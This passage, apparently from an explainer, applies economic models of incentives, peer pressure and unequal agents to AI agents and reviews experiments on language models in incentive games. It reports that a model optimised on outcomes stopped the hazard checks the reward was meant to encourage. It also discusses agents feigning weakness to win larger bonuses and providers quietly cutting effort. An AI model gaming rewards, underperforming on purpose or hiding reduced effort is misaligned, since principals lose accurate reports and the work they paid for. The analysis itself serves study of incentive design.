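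In larger networks, the best slopes depend on every agent's Bonacich centrality, which counts the chains of influence that start from an agent and gives longer chains less weight. The most central agents get the steepest slopes if output is risky enough, but when risk is low, an agent in the middle of a line can get a steeper slope than a more central colleague. This is because an agent's effort makes other people's effort less burdensome, which lowers the firm's wage bill, and the saving is larger when several agents influence the same people. When risk is high, the cost of compensating agents for it outweighs these savings.

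Claveria-Mayol and colleagues chose to have peer pressure change the cost of effort, partly because peer effects appear even when jobs do not interact. They cite a study of fruit pickers who influenced each other even though they worked on separate rows.

In the main version of the model, an agent benefits from having hard-working colleagues. A variant adds ω·Σ_j g_ij·e_j to the agent's cost, so diligent colleagues can raise its effort while lowering its welfare. The firm must then pay more to keep the agent, which makes influence less valuable. If ω equals λ, the two effects cancel and the firm should treat all workers as equally central. This is the network version of Kandel and Lazear's problem, in which the firm gets more effort but has to pay workers for the discomfort.

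### When agents compare wages

*Contracting in Peer Networks* (DeMarzo and Kaniel, 2021) models agents who care about how their wage compares with a weighted average of their peers' wages. The agents also face common shocks, so the usual advice would be to subtract part of a peer's output from an agent's reward. But this widens the gap between their wages. When a peer's output rises, the peer's wage rises and the agent's wage falls, and an agent who compares wages dislikes both changes.

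Pay should therefore fall less with a peer's output, and may even rise. In the earlier example, the best slope was 0.40 and the principal subtracted half of the peer's output, so pay fell by 0.20 for each unit the peer produced. Suppose an agent now values its wage plus δ times its lead over the peer's wage. If δ is 1, the best contract has a slope of 0.20 and pay doesn't depend on the peer's output. If δ is 2, the slope is 0.16 and pay rises by 0.04 for each unit the peer produces. The agents work as hard as before because they now also value getting ahead of the peer.

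DeMarzo and Kaniel find that wage comparison does not change effort, profit or welfare when a single principal employs all the agents and they compare themselves symmetrically. Wage comparison could explain why many studies find that executives' pay rises with other firms' performance, since pay that appears to reward luck may protect executives from earning less than their peers.

With several principals, the result is worse, because a firm that raises its agent's pay makes agents elsewhere feel poorer but doesn't have to compensate them. All the firms therefore set incentives too steep. Effort rises, sometimes beyond the efficient level, and wages rise even more, so profits fall. DeMarzo and Kaniel call this a rat race and expect wage transparency to make it worse. If some agents' wages are less visible than others', a principal can also gain by shifting effort and pay towards those agents,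 even though this makes production less efficient.

### When agents care about each other's welfare

Ray and Weretka (2024), in *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences*, give every agent a weight α on each other agent's welfare, which is positive for altruism and negative for spite. They find that altruistic agents should receive joint rewards and spiteful ones should compete, even though luck is independent across agents. If agents cared only about themselves, the informativeness principle would imply that a peer's output should have no effect on an agent's reward.

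The patch example shows why. Suppose the two patches' results are independent, nobody minds risk, and the team wants both agents to test. If the agents care only about themselves, the team pays each of them 2 on average. If α is 0.1, the team can lower this average to 1.82 by paying the agents only when both patches pass, because an agent that tests then also helps a peer it likes. If α is −0.1, the team can lower it to 1.43 by paying an agent only when its patch passes and its peer's fails, because testing then also deprives a disliked peer of its bonus.

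Ray and Weretka prove more generally that stronger feelings of either kind save the principal money, provided that the agents would accept the work anyway. But the agents may work so hard to protect or frustrate each other that their expected pay doesn't make up for their effort.

Joint rewards also have a weakness, because an altruistic agent in the patch example does better by skipping the tests if it expects its peer to skip them. A spiteful agent under the competitive scheme runs the tests whether or not its peer does. Ray and Weretka find the same pattern under fairly general assumptions, so a principal who needs to rule out low effort may prefer a spiteful team.

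In large teams, altruism changes the best contract more than spite does. In the paper's example with 20 agents, an α of about 4% makes pay 14% as sensitive to each colleague's output as to the agent's own, while an α of about −4% makes it less than 2.3% as sensitive. Altruism reinforces itself because helping one colleague also pleases everyone who cares about that colleague. Spite partly cancels out because hurting one colleague pleases other colleagues whom the agent also dislikes.

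### Experiments with people

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015), in *Peer Pressure and Moral Hazard in Teams*, tested free-riding and peer pressure in a virtual workplace. They asked 246 students, nearly all in groups of ten, to add up tables of 36 numbers for an hour and 40 minutes. A correct answer earned 40 cents and a wrong one cost 20. Students could browse the internet instead whenever they liked.

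Some groups received individual pay, and others shared their earnings equally. In two versions of the shared scheme, students could also see what the others were doing and how much they had produced. Students in the visible version saw a message and a picture of an eye when someone was watching them, while those in the invisible version got no notice.

| Scheme | Correct tables per student, less a deduction for errors | Time spent on the internet | Average earnings |
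|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pay | 21.0 | 11.9% | $27.25 |
| Shared pay | about 14 | 28.5% | $24.45 |
| Shared pay, visible watching | 20.6 | 13.1% | $27.10 |
| Shared pay, invisible watching | about 15 | about 20% | $24.95 |

Students produced about a third less when they shared pay, but nearly all of that loss disappeared when they could see their peers watching them. Students spent 4.4% of their time watching, but they usually watched the whole group at once, so each student was watched 22.4% of the time. Students produced more in the five to ten minutes after someone had watched them.

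Invisible watching did not significantly raise output, although students used it slightly more than visible watching. Both versions showed students how much their peers were producing, so this information alone cannot explain the effect. The effect looks much more like shame than guilt, and it appeared even though the students were anonymous and could not punish each other.

Corgnet, Gunia and Hernán-González compared several ways of using social incentives and found that they raised productivity by similar amounts. But only those that let workers chat were at least as popular as the baseline, which suggests that monitoring on its own burdens workers in a way that output and earnings don't reflect.

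Evidence from a real workplace also points to shame. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) used productivity data from cashiers in a large supermarket chain. When a highly productive cashier joined a shift, the others worked faster, but only those whom that cashier could see. If cashiers were learning from or inspired by faster colleagues, the effect should have come from colleagues they could see. The response was also stronger between people who often worked together.

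According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), the faster cashiers did not slow down to match their colleagues. Mixing fast and slow workers on each shift could therefore have saved the chain 123,529 hours of labour a year, worth about $2.5 million.

The effect was modest. In the working-paper version, Mas and Moretti found that a 10% rise in co-workers' productivity went with 1.7% more effort. The World Economic Forum's *Is productivity contagious?* (2015) puts their estimate, and one from an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Andrea Ichino, at around 1.4–1.5%. It also reports an effect of 1.7% in another firm, where workers with short tenure responded most strongly.

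Corgnet and colleagues describe Falk and Ichino's 2006 experiment, in which students stuffed envelopes for a fixed wage. Students who worked in pairs did significantly better than those who worked alone, and output varied less within pairs than between them. Since pay was fixed, students had no financial reason to pressure a slow partner. So peers can influence effort even without shared pay, perhaps because people tend to match the pace of whoever is nearby.

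### What peer pressure could be in an AI system

People seem to feel less pressure from machines than from other people. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023) found that people performed worse when they worked with algorithms than when they worked with other people, especially under team pay. This is evidence about the humans in a mixed team. For an AI agent, "peer pressure" could mean either a penalty in its reward or a learned tendency to follow its peers.

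A developer can write the penalty into a training score, for example by deducting points when an agent does less than its peer, and a customer can write it into a provider's contract. Either way, someone has to measure what the agent did. If they measure output, the penalty is a form of relative performance evaluation. If they count tests run or tokens used, the developer could reward that number directly, and the agent may learn to run pointless tests under either the penalty or the reward. A penalty adds something new, and comes closest to shame, when a peer can see what the principal can't. For instance, a second agent may have read the first one's logs and be able to report how carefully it worked.

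The shape of the penalty matters as much here as in the theory. If an agent loses points only for doing less than its peer, two agents that both skip the tests lose nothing. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but the developer has to know what standard is reasonable. The welfare loss is different from the one in the theory. A provider that pays a penalty loses money and may ask for a higher fee in return. In training, nobody pays the penalty, so the more obvious loss is computation spent on effort that isn't worth it.

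Even without a penalty, a model trained on human writing might have learned to match the care or the conclusions of other agents when it can see their work, even if nothing in its current reward depends on them. This tendency need not raise average effort. Suppose two agents would supply efforts of 1 and 0.4 on their own, and each moves a quarter of the way from that level towards the other's actual effort. Their efforts become 0.88 and 0.52, so the careless agent improves and the careful one gets worse by the same amount. The fast cashiers did not slow down in this way, but a language model might not behave like them.

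The principal can remove a penalty by changing the score or the contract, though a model trained under the penalty may keep the habits it learned. A tendency to follow peers is already part of the finished model, so the simplest way for the principal to manage it is to control what each agent sees. For instance, the principal could show a careless agent a careful agent's test log and keep the careful agent from seeing the careless one's work.

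## When should a weaker agent face steeper incentives?

In the standard model of hidden effort, a weaker agent should face flatter incentives than a stronger one. Peer pressure can reverse this if the agents' rewards carry little risk and the principal has to compensate them for the pressure. Limited liability can reverse it too, because a weaker agent may need a larger bonus to work at all. Applying these models to AI agents is again an extrapolation.

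### The usual answer

Suppose a weaker agent is one with a higher cost of effort c, such as a coding agent that needs twice as much computation to check a patch equally well. The best slope found earlier, b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²), falls as c rises. If r and σ² both equal 1, the best slope is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.33 when c = 2. At any slope the two agents bear the same risk, but a steeper slope raises the weaker agent's effort by only half as much, so the principal gets less in return for compensating the agent's risk.

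A weaker agent also gets a lower slope if "weaker" means that a unit of its effort produces less output. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues model agent i's effort as adding θ_i·e_i to output, and find that more productive workers respond more strongly to incentives. Without peer effects, their rule gives a slope of θ²/(θ² + r·σ²). If r·σ² is 1, an agent with a θ of 1 gets a slope of 0.5, and an agent half as productive gets 0.2.

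If r is zero, both agents get a slope of 1, however weak one of them is. Peer pressure can then give either agent the steeper slope.

### Why pressure can favour the weaker agent

Suppose two agents work separately but can see each other's effort. Each loses (λ/2)(e_1 − e_2)² when their efforts differ, where λ is now the strength of the pressure to match. This pressure had no effect on two equal agents, but it matters when their costs differ.

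Leave out risk for the moment. Agent i's payoff, with j as its peer, is

s_i + b_i·e_i − c_i·e_i²/2 − (λ/2)(e_i − e_j)²

and the agent adds effort until

b_i = c_i·e_i + λ(e_i − e_j)

Through the fixed sums, the principal ends up paying for both agents' effort and discomfort, and is left with

e_1 + e_2 − c_1·e_1²/2 − c_2·e_2²/2 − λ(e_1 − e_2)²

This is largest when c_i·e_i = 1 − 2λ(e_i − e_j). Putting that into the agent's own condition gives the best slope:

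b_i = 1 − λ(e_i − e_j)

The weaker agent works less than the stronger one, so its slope is above 1 and the stronger agent's slope is below 1.

The slopes differ because each agent ignores how its effort affects the other. When the weaker agent works a little harder, the gap narrows and both agents feel less pressure. The weaker agent takes its own relief into account but not its peer's, which is worth λ(e_1 − e_2) for each unit of effort. The principal benefits from the peer's relief because it can pay the peer a smaller fixed sum, so it sets the weaker agent's slope at 1, the value of a unit of output, plus λ(e_1 − e_2). Extra effort by the stronger agent widens the gap and burdens its peer, so the principal subtracts the same amount from the stronger agent's slope.

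Suppose, using invented numbers, that the costs are 1 for the stronger agent and 2 for the weaker one, and that λ is 0.5. Without pressure, their efforts would be 1 and 0.5, both at a slope of 1. With pressure, the best efforts are 0.8 and 0.6, at slopes of 0.9 and 1.1. The weaker agent's steeper slope closes only part of the gap, so it still works less.

### When the order reverses

Risk pushes the other way, because a steep slope for the weaker agent still buys little effort for the risk it creates. If both agents have the same r and σ², the weaker agent's slope is steeper only as long as

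r·σ² < 2λ/(c_1·c_2 + λ(c_1 + c_2))

In the example the limit is about 0.29. Stronger pressure raises it, but never above 2/(c_1 + c_2), which is 0.67 here. A large provider should fall well below the limit, but a small one may not. (Closer monitoring of the costlier agent would reduce its σ², but that is a separate decision.)

The order also reverses if the principal doesn't have to compensate anyone for the pressure, as when the pressure is a penalty in two models' training scores for unequal effort. The developer pays only for the computation, so it wants the efforts that would be best without pressure, 1 from the stronger model and 0.5 from the weaker. But the penalty makes the two efforts more equal. The best slopes offset this, and they are 1.25 for the stronger model and 0.75 for the weaker one.

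| Costs of 1 and 2, λ = 0.5 | Stronger agent's effort | Weaker agent's effort | Stronger agent's slope | Weaker agent's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensated pressure, no risk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Compensated pressure, r·σ² = 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Compensated pressure, r·σ² = 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Uncompensated pressure, no risk | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In between, suppose the principal bears a fraction φ of the agents' losses from pressure. Without risk, the best slope becomes

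b_i = 1 + (1 − 2φ)·λ(e_i − e_j)

so the weaker agent should have the steeper slope only if the principal bears more than half of the losses. For a provider that can turn down the contract, φ should be close to 1. For a penalty in a training score it is close to 0, and a developer who finds itself correcting for such a penalty should probably just delete it.

### What published models conclude

The steeper-slope result has a precedent in Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe's *When the Talented Should Receive Weaker Incentives* (2004), which studies two groups of workers who differ in productivity and feel pressure to match the other group's average effort. Their example is a hospital department with specialist and assistant physicians, where management sees how many patients the department treats but not who treated them. They conclude that the principal always gives the less productive agents stronger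 incentives, although those agents still work less.

The result depends on the assumptions that the agents are risk-neutral, the principal can observe who is less productive, and fixed pay compensates everyone for the pressure. The pressure can take many forms, as long as falling short of the other group is at least as unpleasant as exceeding it by the same amount.

In one of these forms, only agents that fall behind feel pressure. The slopes in the example above then become 0.86 for the stronger agent and exactly 1 for the weaker one. The weaker agent earns no extra reward because its effort no longer relieves anyone else. The stronger agent's slope stays below 1 because its effort still makes its peer feel worse.

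Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe's model also implies that an agent that produces nothing should still put in some effort, because this relieves the pressure on its colleagues. That may be reasonable in a hospital ward, where the colleagues' discomfort is real, but the effort would waste computation if the pressure is only a number in a training score.

The published version, *When Should the Talented Receive Weaker Incentives?* (Hehenkamp and Kaarboe, 2006), is more cautious. Its title is now a question, and the abstract says only that the principal has to adjust incentives away from those that would be best without pressure.

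Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model a team produces a joint outcome, and each agent's effort can make its colleagues' effort more productive. The best contract gives steeper incentives to agents who are more productive or more central, meaning that their effort leads to more useful effort from others. A bonus for the team's success does little to motivate an agent whose effort barely affects it.

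The two models give different results because their assumptions differ. Dasaratha and colleagues' model has no peer pressure, so a weak agent's effort brings its peers no relief. It also rules out negative payments, so the principal cannot make pay rise steeply with output and recover the money through the fixed sum. The model allows for risk aversion too, and the full version of the paper, *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), notes that an agent who places little value on an extra dollar is a less appealing recipient of incentive pay.

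Even in this model, stronger agents do not always get steeper incentives. If agents are nearly risk-neutral, the best contract requires the more productive ones to be less central. *Contracting a crowd of heterogeneous agents* (2025) likewise finds that steeper incentives go to more influential agents, and a weak agent could be influential.

A weaker agent can also need a steeper slope without any pressure if the work is only as good as its worst part. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues study a team whose output equals the lowest effort, so working harder than the rest adds nothing. Workers who get less help from colleagues find effort harder, so they need steeper pay to match the others' effort.

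The same reasoning applies to the two agents with costs of 1 and 2. Suppose one writes a new feature and the other writes the database changes it needs, and the result is only as good as the worse half. Both must supply the same effort e, and an agent with cost c_i needs a slope of c_i·e to do so, so the weaker agent's slope is always twice the stronger agent's. Without risk, the slopes are 0.33 and 0.67. Risk lowers both but preserves the ratio, so this argument for giving the weaker agent steeper incentives is more robust than the one based on peer pressure.

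### The smallest bonus that works

Under limited liability, a weaker agent may need a larger bonus even if nobody feels pressure or minds risk. Suppose an agent either makes an effort or doesn't, and receives a bonus if it succeeds. The smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is

bonus = cost of effort / gain in the probability of success

In the earlier patch example, testing costs 1 and raises the chance of passing review from 0.4 to 0.8, so the bonus is 2.5. If testing costs a weaker agent 2, the bonus must be 5. It must also be 5 if testing costs the weaker agent 1 but raises its chance of passing only from 0.4 to 0.6.

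*Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example in which two agents work on a joint project worth 1. Effort costs each agent 0.05 and raises the chance of success by 0.5 for the stronger agent and by 0.25 for the weaker one. The principal does best by offering the stronger agent 10% of the project's value and the weaker agent 20%. After the cost of effort, the weaker agent earns 0.10 on average and the stronger agent earns 0.025.

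A larger bonus is worth paying only if the work is valuable enough. Let v be the value of a success to the principal, p the chance of success with effort and Δ the gain from effort. The effort brings the principal v·Δ and costs it an expected p·c/Δ in bonuses, so it should buy the effort only if

v > p·c/Δ²

For the stronger agent in the patch example, a passing patch must be worth more than 5 for the principal to gain from rewarding testing. The threshold rises to 10 if testing costs the agent twice as much, and to 15 if testing is half as effective. A principal who could observe effort and pay for it directly would buy the less effective agent's testing whenever a passing patch is worth more than 5. If a passing patch is worth 12, that testing would be efficient, but the bonus needed to induce it is too expensive for the principal.

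*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) shows that the returns to extra effort can fall quickly in language models. Across 60 tasks that a personal assistant might do, a policy that gave the models more resources cost 4.8 times as much and raised success on the hardest type of task from 0.60 to 1.00. Since the success rate cannot exceed 1, the extra spending can increase successes per dollar only if the rate starts below 1/4.8, or about 0.21. However, a principal may care more about reliability than about this ratio. If the 4.8 multiple holds for the hardest tasks, the 0.40 increase justifies the extra spending when a success is worth at least 9.5 times the cost of an ordinary attempt.

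The minimum-bonus argument also depends on effort being all or nothing. Suppose instead that the agent can choose any effort e at a cost of c·e²/2, and that its chance of success is p_0 + e. A bonus of b leads it to choose e = b/c, and the bonus that is best for the principal is

b = (v − c·p_0)/2

If the agent never succeeds without effort, p_0 is zero and the bonus is v/2 for both strong and weak agents. If p_0 is positive, the higher-cost agent should get the smaller bonus, because more of its bonus money goes to successes that would have happened without effort. With v at 1 and p_0 at 0.2, the best bonus is 0.4 for an agent with a cost of 1 and 0.3 for one with a cost of 2. The case for giving a weaker agent a larger bonus is therefore strongest when a task has a definite step that an agent either takes or skips, such as running a slow test suite, and weak when the agent can think a bit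 more or a bit less.

*Incentive Effects of Peer Pressure in Organizations* (Daido, 2006) examines how peer pressure changes the minimum bonus each agent needs. Two agents work on one project, and each feels pressure when its effort cost differs from the other's. This pressure always reduces the stronger agent's bonus, because working brings its cost closer to its peer's. The weaker agent feels pressure if it shirks while its peer works, but also if both work, because its cost is then higher than its peer's. Pressure therefore raises the weaker agent's bonus only if its effort cost is far enough above the stronger agent's.

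For example, suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both agents work and 0.4 if only one does, and each agent dislikes having a higher effort cost than its peer as much as having a lower one. If the effort costs are 1 and 3, pressure of strength 0.2 in Daido's model reduces the stronger agent's bonus from 2.5 to 2 and raises the weaker agent's from 7.5 to 8. If the costs are 1 and 1.5, both bonuses fall, and the weaker agent's goes from 3.75 to 3.5. The weaker agent has the larger bonus with or without pressure, so in these examples pressure only changes the size of the difference.

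Pressure can also lead the principal to seek too much effort. In *Peer Effects and Incentives*, Kräkel (2015) finds that when agents with limited liability compare their performance, the principal may prefer inefficiently high effort, even though the agents then keep more for themselves.

### Comparing unequal agents

So far each agent's reward has depended on its own output or on the team's. It can also depend on a comparison with other agents' outputs. Fleckinger and colleagues find that, if the principal can observe ability, low-skilled agents should get the larger bonuses under relative evaluation, and talented agents should get them under joint rewards.

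To see why, suppose a weaker agent is less likely to succeed, but effort helps both agents equally. A stronger agent's patch passes with probability 0.9 if the agent tests it and 0.5 otherwise. For the weaker agent, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Testing lowers each agent's payoff by 1, and the results are independent. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes each agent test its patch if its peer also tests.

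| The agent receives the bonus when | Stronger agent's bonus | Weaker agent's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| its own patch passes | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| its own patch passes and its peer's fails | 8.33 | 25.00 |
| both patches pass | 3.57 | 2.78 |

A strong agent rarely fails, so if a weak agent's prize depends on its strong peer failing, the prize has to be very large. Under joint rewards, the weak agent benefits from its peer's reliability, while the strong agent's reward depends on a less reliable peer. The principal pays each agent the same on average under all three schemes, so the weaker agent's payment of 25 is larger only because it is made less often.

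If the principal cannot adjust the bonuses, comparing unequal agents tends to discourage them. Fleckinger and colleagues cite a study of golf tournaments in which less talented players performed worse when highly skilled players took part. They also cite a study of service representatives at financial institutions, where the strongest performers did worse and the weakest did better after team rewards replaced individual pay.

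The earlier tournament can illustrate this discouragement. When the two agents were equal, a prize gap of 3.54 led each to supply an effort of 1. If one agent instead has a head start of 2 units of output, perhaps because its provider trained it on similar code, near ties become much less likely. A little more effort then rarely changes the winner, because the favourite will probably win anyway, so both agents reduce their effort to 0.37.

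A handicap solves this problem. If the principal deducts 2 units from the favourite's output before ranking, near ties become as likely as before, and both agents return to an effort of 1 without larger prizes. When reviewers choose between two patches, the principal could ask them to prefer the favourite's patch only if it is clearly better.

A handicap changes who is likely to win, but it doesn't give the weaker agent a steeper incentive, because an extra unit of effort still raises both agents' chances at the same rate. If effort is twice as hard for the weaker agent, the stronger agent supplies twice as much effort with or without a handicap. To motivate the weaker agent more, the principal has to give it a larger prize gap.

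For example, the agents who feel pressure should have slopes of 0.9 and 1.1. A tournament can reproduce these incentives with a prize gap of 3.19 for the stronger agent and 3.90 for the weaker one. To keep the contest even, it also needs a handicap of 0.2, the difference between their efforts.

### Fairness, cost and feigned weakness

Chen and colleagues consider it unfair for the agent who contributes more to receive the smaller share. They call a contract fair if no agent would gain by swapping shares with another, once all agents can adjust their effort. In their example, the stronger agent would gain by swapping its 10% share for the weaker agent's 20%. It would keep 0.05 instead of 0.025, even though the weaker agent would stop working if its share fell to 10%.

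To remedy this, they set a minimum share for every agent who works. In the example, this raises the stronger agent's share from 10% to 13.3% and leaves the weaker agent's at 20%. The principal's expected profit falls from 0.525 to 0.50, whereas giving both agents 20% would reduce it to 0.45. A fair contract can still give the weaker agent the steeper incentive.

Whether fairness matters to an AI model is unclear, but a provider that learns a weaker competitor gets twice its share may well ask for more or leave. If the principal is free to set fixed sums, it can use them to raise the stronger provider's total pay without changing either agent's share. In the peer-pressure example, the weaker agent receives 0.37 in total and the stronger one 0.33, but only because neither can earn anything elsewhere. A stronger provider would normally have better alternatives and receive a larger fixed sum.

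The bigger objection to steeper slopes under peer pressure is that they gain the principal very little. In the example without risk, the principal gets 0.70 with the best pair of slopes and 0.694 with the best single slope for both agents, which is 0.97. If the principal could stop the agents from seeing each other's effort, the pressure would disappear and the principal would get 0.75. This is usually easy to arrange for AI agents that work on separate tasks, and the principal then has no need to consider unequal slopes.

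The best pair of slopes also requires negative fixed sums. The stronger agent would have to pay 0.39 up front and the weaker one 0.29, which limited liability rules out.

Paying larger bonuses to weaker agents also gives strong agents a reason to pretend to be weak. In the patch example, suppose the principal pays a bonus of 2.5 to agents it considers strong and 5 to agents whose tests it considers half as effective. A strong agent that tests every patch keeps 1 on average. If it tests only half of its patches, its pass rate falls from 80% to the 60% that the principal expects of a weak agent. It would then qualify for the larger bonus and keep 2.5 on average, while the principal would pay more for worse patches.

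If the weaker agent's only disadvantage is a higher cost of testing, a strong agent can pretend to be weak even more easily. Both types pass at the same rate, so it doesn't have to spoil any work. It would receive a bonus of 5 and keep 3.

If the principal sets handicaps according to past results, an agent has a reason to lose a few unimportant contests to get a head start in an important one. A full handicap also removes a provider's reward for building a better model, since any improvement leads to an equal deduction.

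Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe avoid the problem by assuming that pay depends on something the principal can verify, such as a worker's training or position. A principal that buys from AI providers can verify less, because a model's name is easy to change and an agent can underperform on an ability test as well as on the job. A developer has better information about models it trains itself, including their size and how much computation they use.

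A principal that cannot tell the agents apart can offer everyone the same bonus, so that no agent gains by feigning weakness. It must then choose between a bonus of 5, which overpays the strong agent, and a bonus of 2.5, which does not get the weak agent to test. With one agent of each kind, the larger bonus costs the principal an extra 4 on average and raises the weak agent's chance of passing by 0.2. The larger bonus is worth paying only if a passing patch is worth more than 20, compared with 15 if the principal knows which agent is which.

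## Do AI agents respond to rewards and to peers as the models assume?

Some language models respond to a stated incentive almost exactly as the economic models predict, while others understand the incentive but don't act on it. Peers also influence some language models, but the experiments mostly measure whether a model copies an answer or a shortcut, and they don't test whether it works harder to avoid falling behind.

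Stated incentives, training scores and payments to providers need separate evidence, and most of the experiments bear only on stated incentives.

### Incentives stated in a prompt

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's problem of free-riding in teams into a text game, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each agent has to pick one of several options, and it can see their values but not which one is unsafe. Only a teammate can find that out, by paying a fee and giving up the reward for a question of its own. The teammate can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if every agent picks the most valuable safe option.

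To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the teammate's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the tested model checked for the hazard and failed if it did not. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together, and Malenfant varied the tested model's share of it. The model could instead earn 0.35 by answering its own question. A self-interested agent should therefore check when

share > 0.35 + fee

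With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent should check only when its share is above 0.45. Below that point, checking still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model across nine fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started to check more often than not at a share that was on average only 0.013 away from the prediction. The average error was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never checked when it stood to lose 0.05 and always checked when it stood to gain 0.05.

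Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked more than half the time at every share, so they had no switching point to compare with the prediction. Fable checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off. Both models always identified the better-paying choice when asked, so errors in arithmetic don't explain this. Fable sometimes wrote that it would lose by checking but that the teammate's safety came first.

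Opus fits the theory less well than we would expect from its small average error. It checked in 14.8% of decisions when checking lowered its payoff by 0.05, but in 46.3% of all decisions where checking lowered its payoff by any amount. So it must have checked more often when the loss was larger. Altruism would lower the share at which an agent starts to check, but it could produce this pattern only if Opus valued its teammate's payoff more than its own.

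In the full, unscripted game, each agent earns 0.35 for answering its own question, 0.15 for picking the right option and 0.50 if the team succeeds. If both check, each earns 0.65 minus the fee, compared with 0.35 if both answer their own questions, so the pair should check as long as the fee is below 0.30. But an agent whose teammate checks can earn 0.50 by answering its own question and acting on the teammate's warning, so a self-interested agent should stop checking once the fee exceeds 0.15.

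Sol checked 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Opus checked 45.6% of the time at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Both switched away from checking at a fee near 0.30, the best switching point for the pair, so they free-rode less than the theory predicts. This isn't necessarily altruism, because a self-interested agent that expects its teammate to make the same choice would also switch at 0.30.

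In the full game, Fable checked only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, although it had almost always checked when its teammate followed a script. This is possibly because checking cannot make the team succeed unless the teammate checks too. A principal could not have predicted Fable's behaviour in the full game from the scripted test.

Many weaker models could not play the game well enough for incentives to matter. At a fee of 0.10, Sol's teams always succeeded, but 11 of the 14 open-weight models succeeded less often than random choice, which succeeded 11.7% of the time. Mistral NeMo 12B gave answers in the required format only 7.4% of the time. For these models, Kolt's view that AI agents lack competence rather than motivation seems right.

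Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out. Agents with cooperative partners broke the contract in 16–90% of episodes, even when it was easy to honour. The rate fell to 2.8–13.1% when the prompt contained either an instruction to comply or a description of institutional incentives. Since an instruction alone can change behaviour, the agents given incentives may have been obeying the prompt rather than comparing payoffs. Malenfant's scripted test is better evidence that agents respond to incentives, because it varied the size of the incentive and three models switched close to the point where the ranking of the payoffs changed.

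### Incentives applied through training or payment

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) studied an agent that receives a fixed share of the value of its answers and pays for its own computation. The agent chooses which of two language models to run and how many tokens to use, and the principal sees only the accuracy of the answers. A provider that can swap models or cut reasoning time without telling the customer is in a similar position.

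For six small open-weight models, Sreenivas and Larson measured how accuracy rose with the number of tokens x, and found that it closely followed the curve

accuracy = M·(1 − e^(−K·(x − x_0)))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, K is how quickly accuracy approaches M as the model uses more tokens, and x_0 is the number of tokens the model uses before it gets anything right.

Because the curve flattens, a steeper slope adds little effort unless it makes the agent change models. For example, suppose the agent answers maths questions with either a 1B Llama model or a 3B one that costs four times as much per token. According to the fitted curves, the agent should switch to the 3B model when the agent's share reaches 0.37, which raises accuracy from 47% to 70%. Doubling the share from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy only from 74% to 78%. The principal therefore does best with a share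 at the switching point, or slightly above it in case the estimate is off.

Sreenivas and Larson then let an agent learn by trial and error over 2,000 rounds. In ten of the fourteen pairings they tested, theory predicted a switch at some feasible share, and the agent learned to switch within 16% of that point. For the two Llama models, it switched at a share of 0.41. In the other four pairings, it correctly learned to use the same model throughout.

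However, this agent was a bandit algorithm, not a language model. A bandit algorithm is a simple learner that tries options and comes to favour those that have earned the highest rewards. An algorithm built to maximise a reward should eventually find the best response, and the researchers gave this one inputs that matched the shape of the theoretical solution. A version without these inputs showed similar trends but learned more slowly. The experiment mainly shows that the calculation still works when accuracy is noisy.

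They also had three larger language models act as the agent and choose between the two Llama models. The prompt gave the prices, the goal of maximising profit and the results of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the larger Llama model more often as the share rose, though two of them chose it too often at low shares. All three also spent fewer tokens than would have maximised their own profit, so a principal who relied on the theory would have expected more effort than they supplied. The trial was small, with about 200 rounds per model, and involved no training, so it is evidence only about stated incentives.

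Malenfant's work comes closer to training a language model on the reward itself. In one experiment, each model used a method called GEPA to review its own scored attempts and rewrite its instructions to raise the game's payoff. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which it checked fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so Muse could succeed by picking the second-highest without checking.

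When Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% with its new instructions, compared with 89.1% with its original ones. Rewarding the outcome moved Muse's behaviour in the direction of the reward but removed the effort that the reward was meant to encourage. This is still a best response, since Muse found a way to earn the same payoff with less effort. The effect also varied between runs. One of three sets of rewritten instructions led Opus to check every time, while the other two led it to almost never check.

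GEPA changes the prompt, not the model's weights. Malenfant also changed the weights of several open-weight models. For one of them, SmolLM3-3B, imitating scripted examples raised team success from 0.9% to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning alone left it near its starting rate. But the reinforcement learning rewarded well-formed reasoning and a match with the intended action, not the agent's payoff in the game, so we can learn little from it about how training on a steeper incentive would change effort.

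*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* describes something like free-riding between agents that take turns working on a problem, where one agent does most of the work and the other contributes little. The proposed remedy includes measuring how much each agent's contribution influenced the result. None of these experiments trained a language model at several incentive slopes to see whether its effort rose with the slope, as the formula e = b/c predicts.

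The claim with the least experimental support is that a provider changes what it supplies when its pay changes. None of these researchers varied a real provider's pay. The evidence is still the change to Claude Code's default effort level and resellers' substitution of one model for another. These cases show that some sellers adjust inputs that customers don't see, but not how much a provider would improve its service if a customer offered it a larger share of the value.

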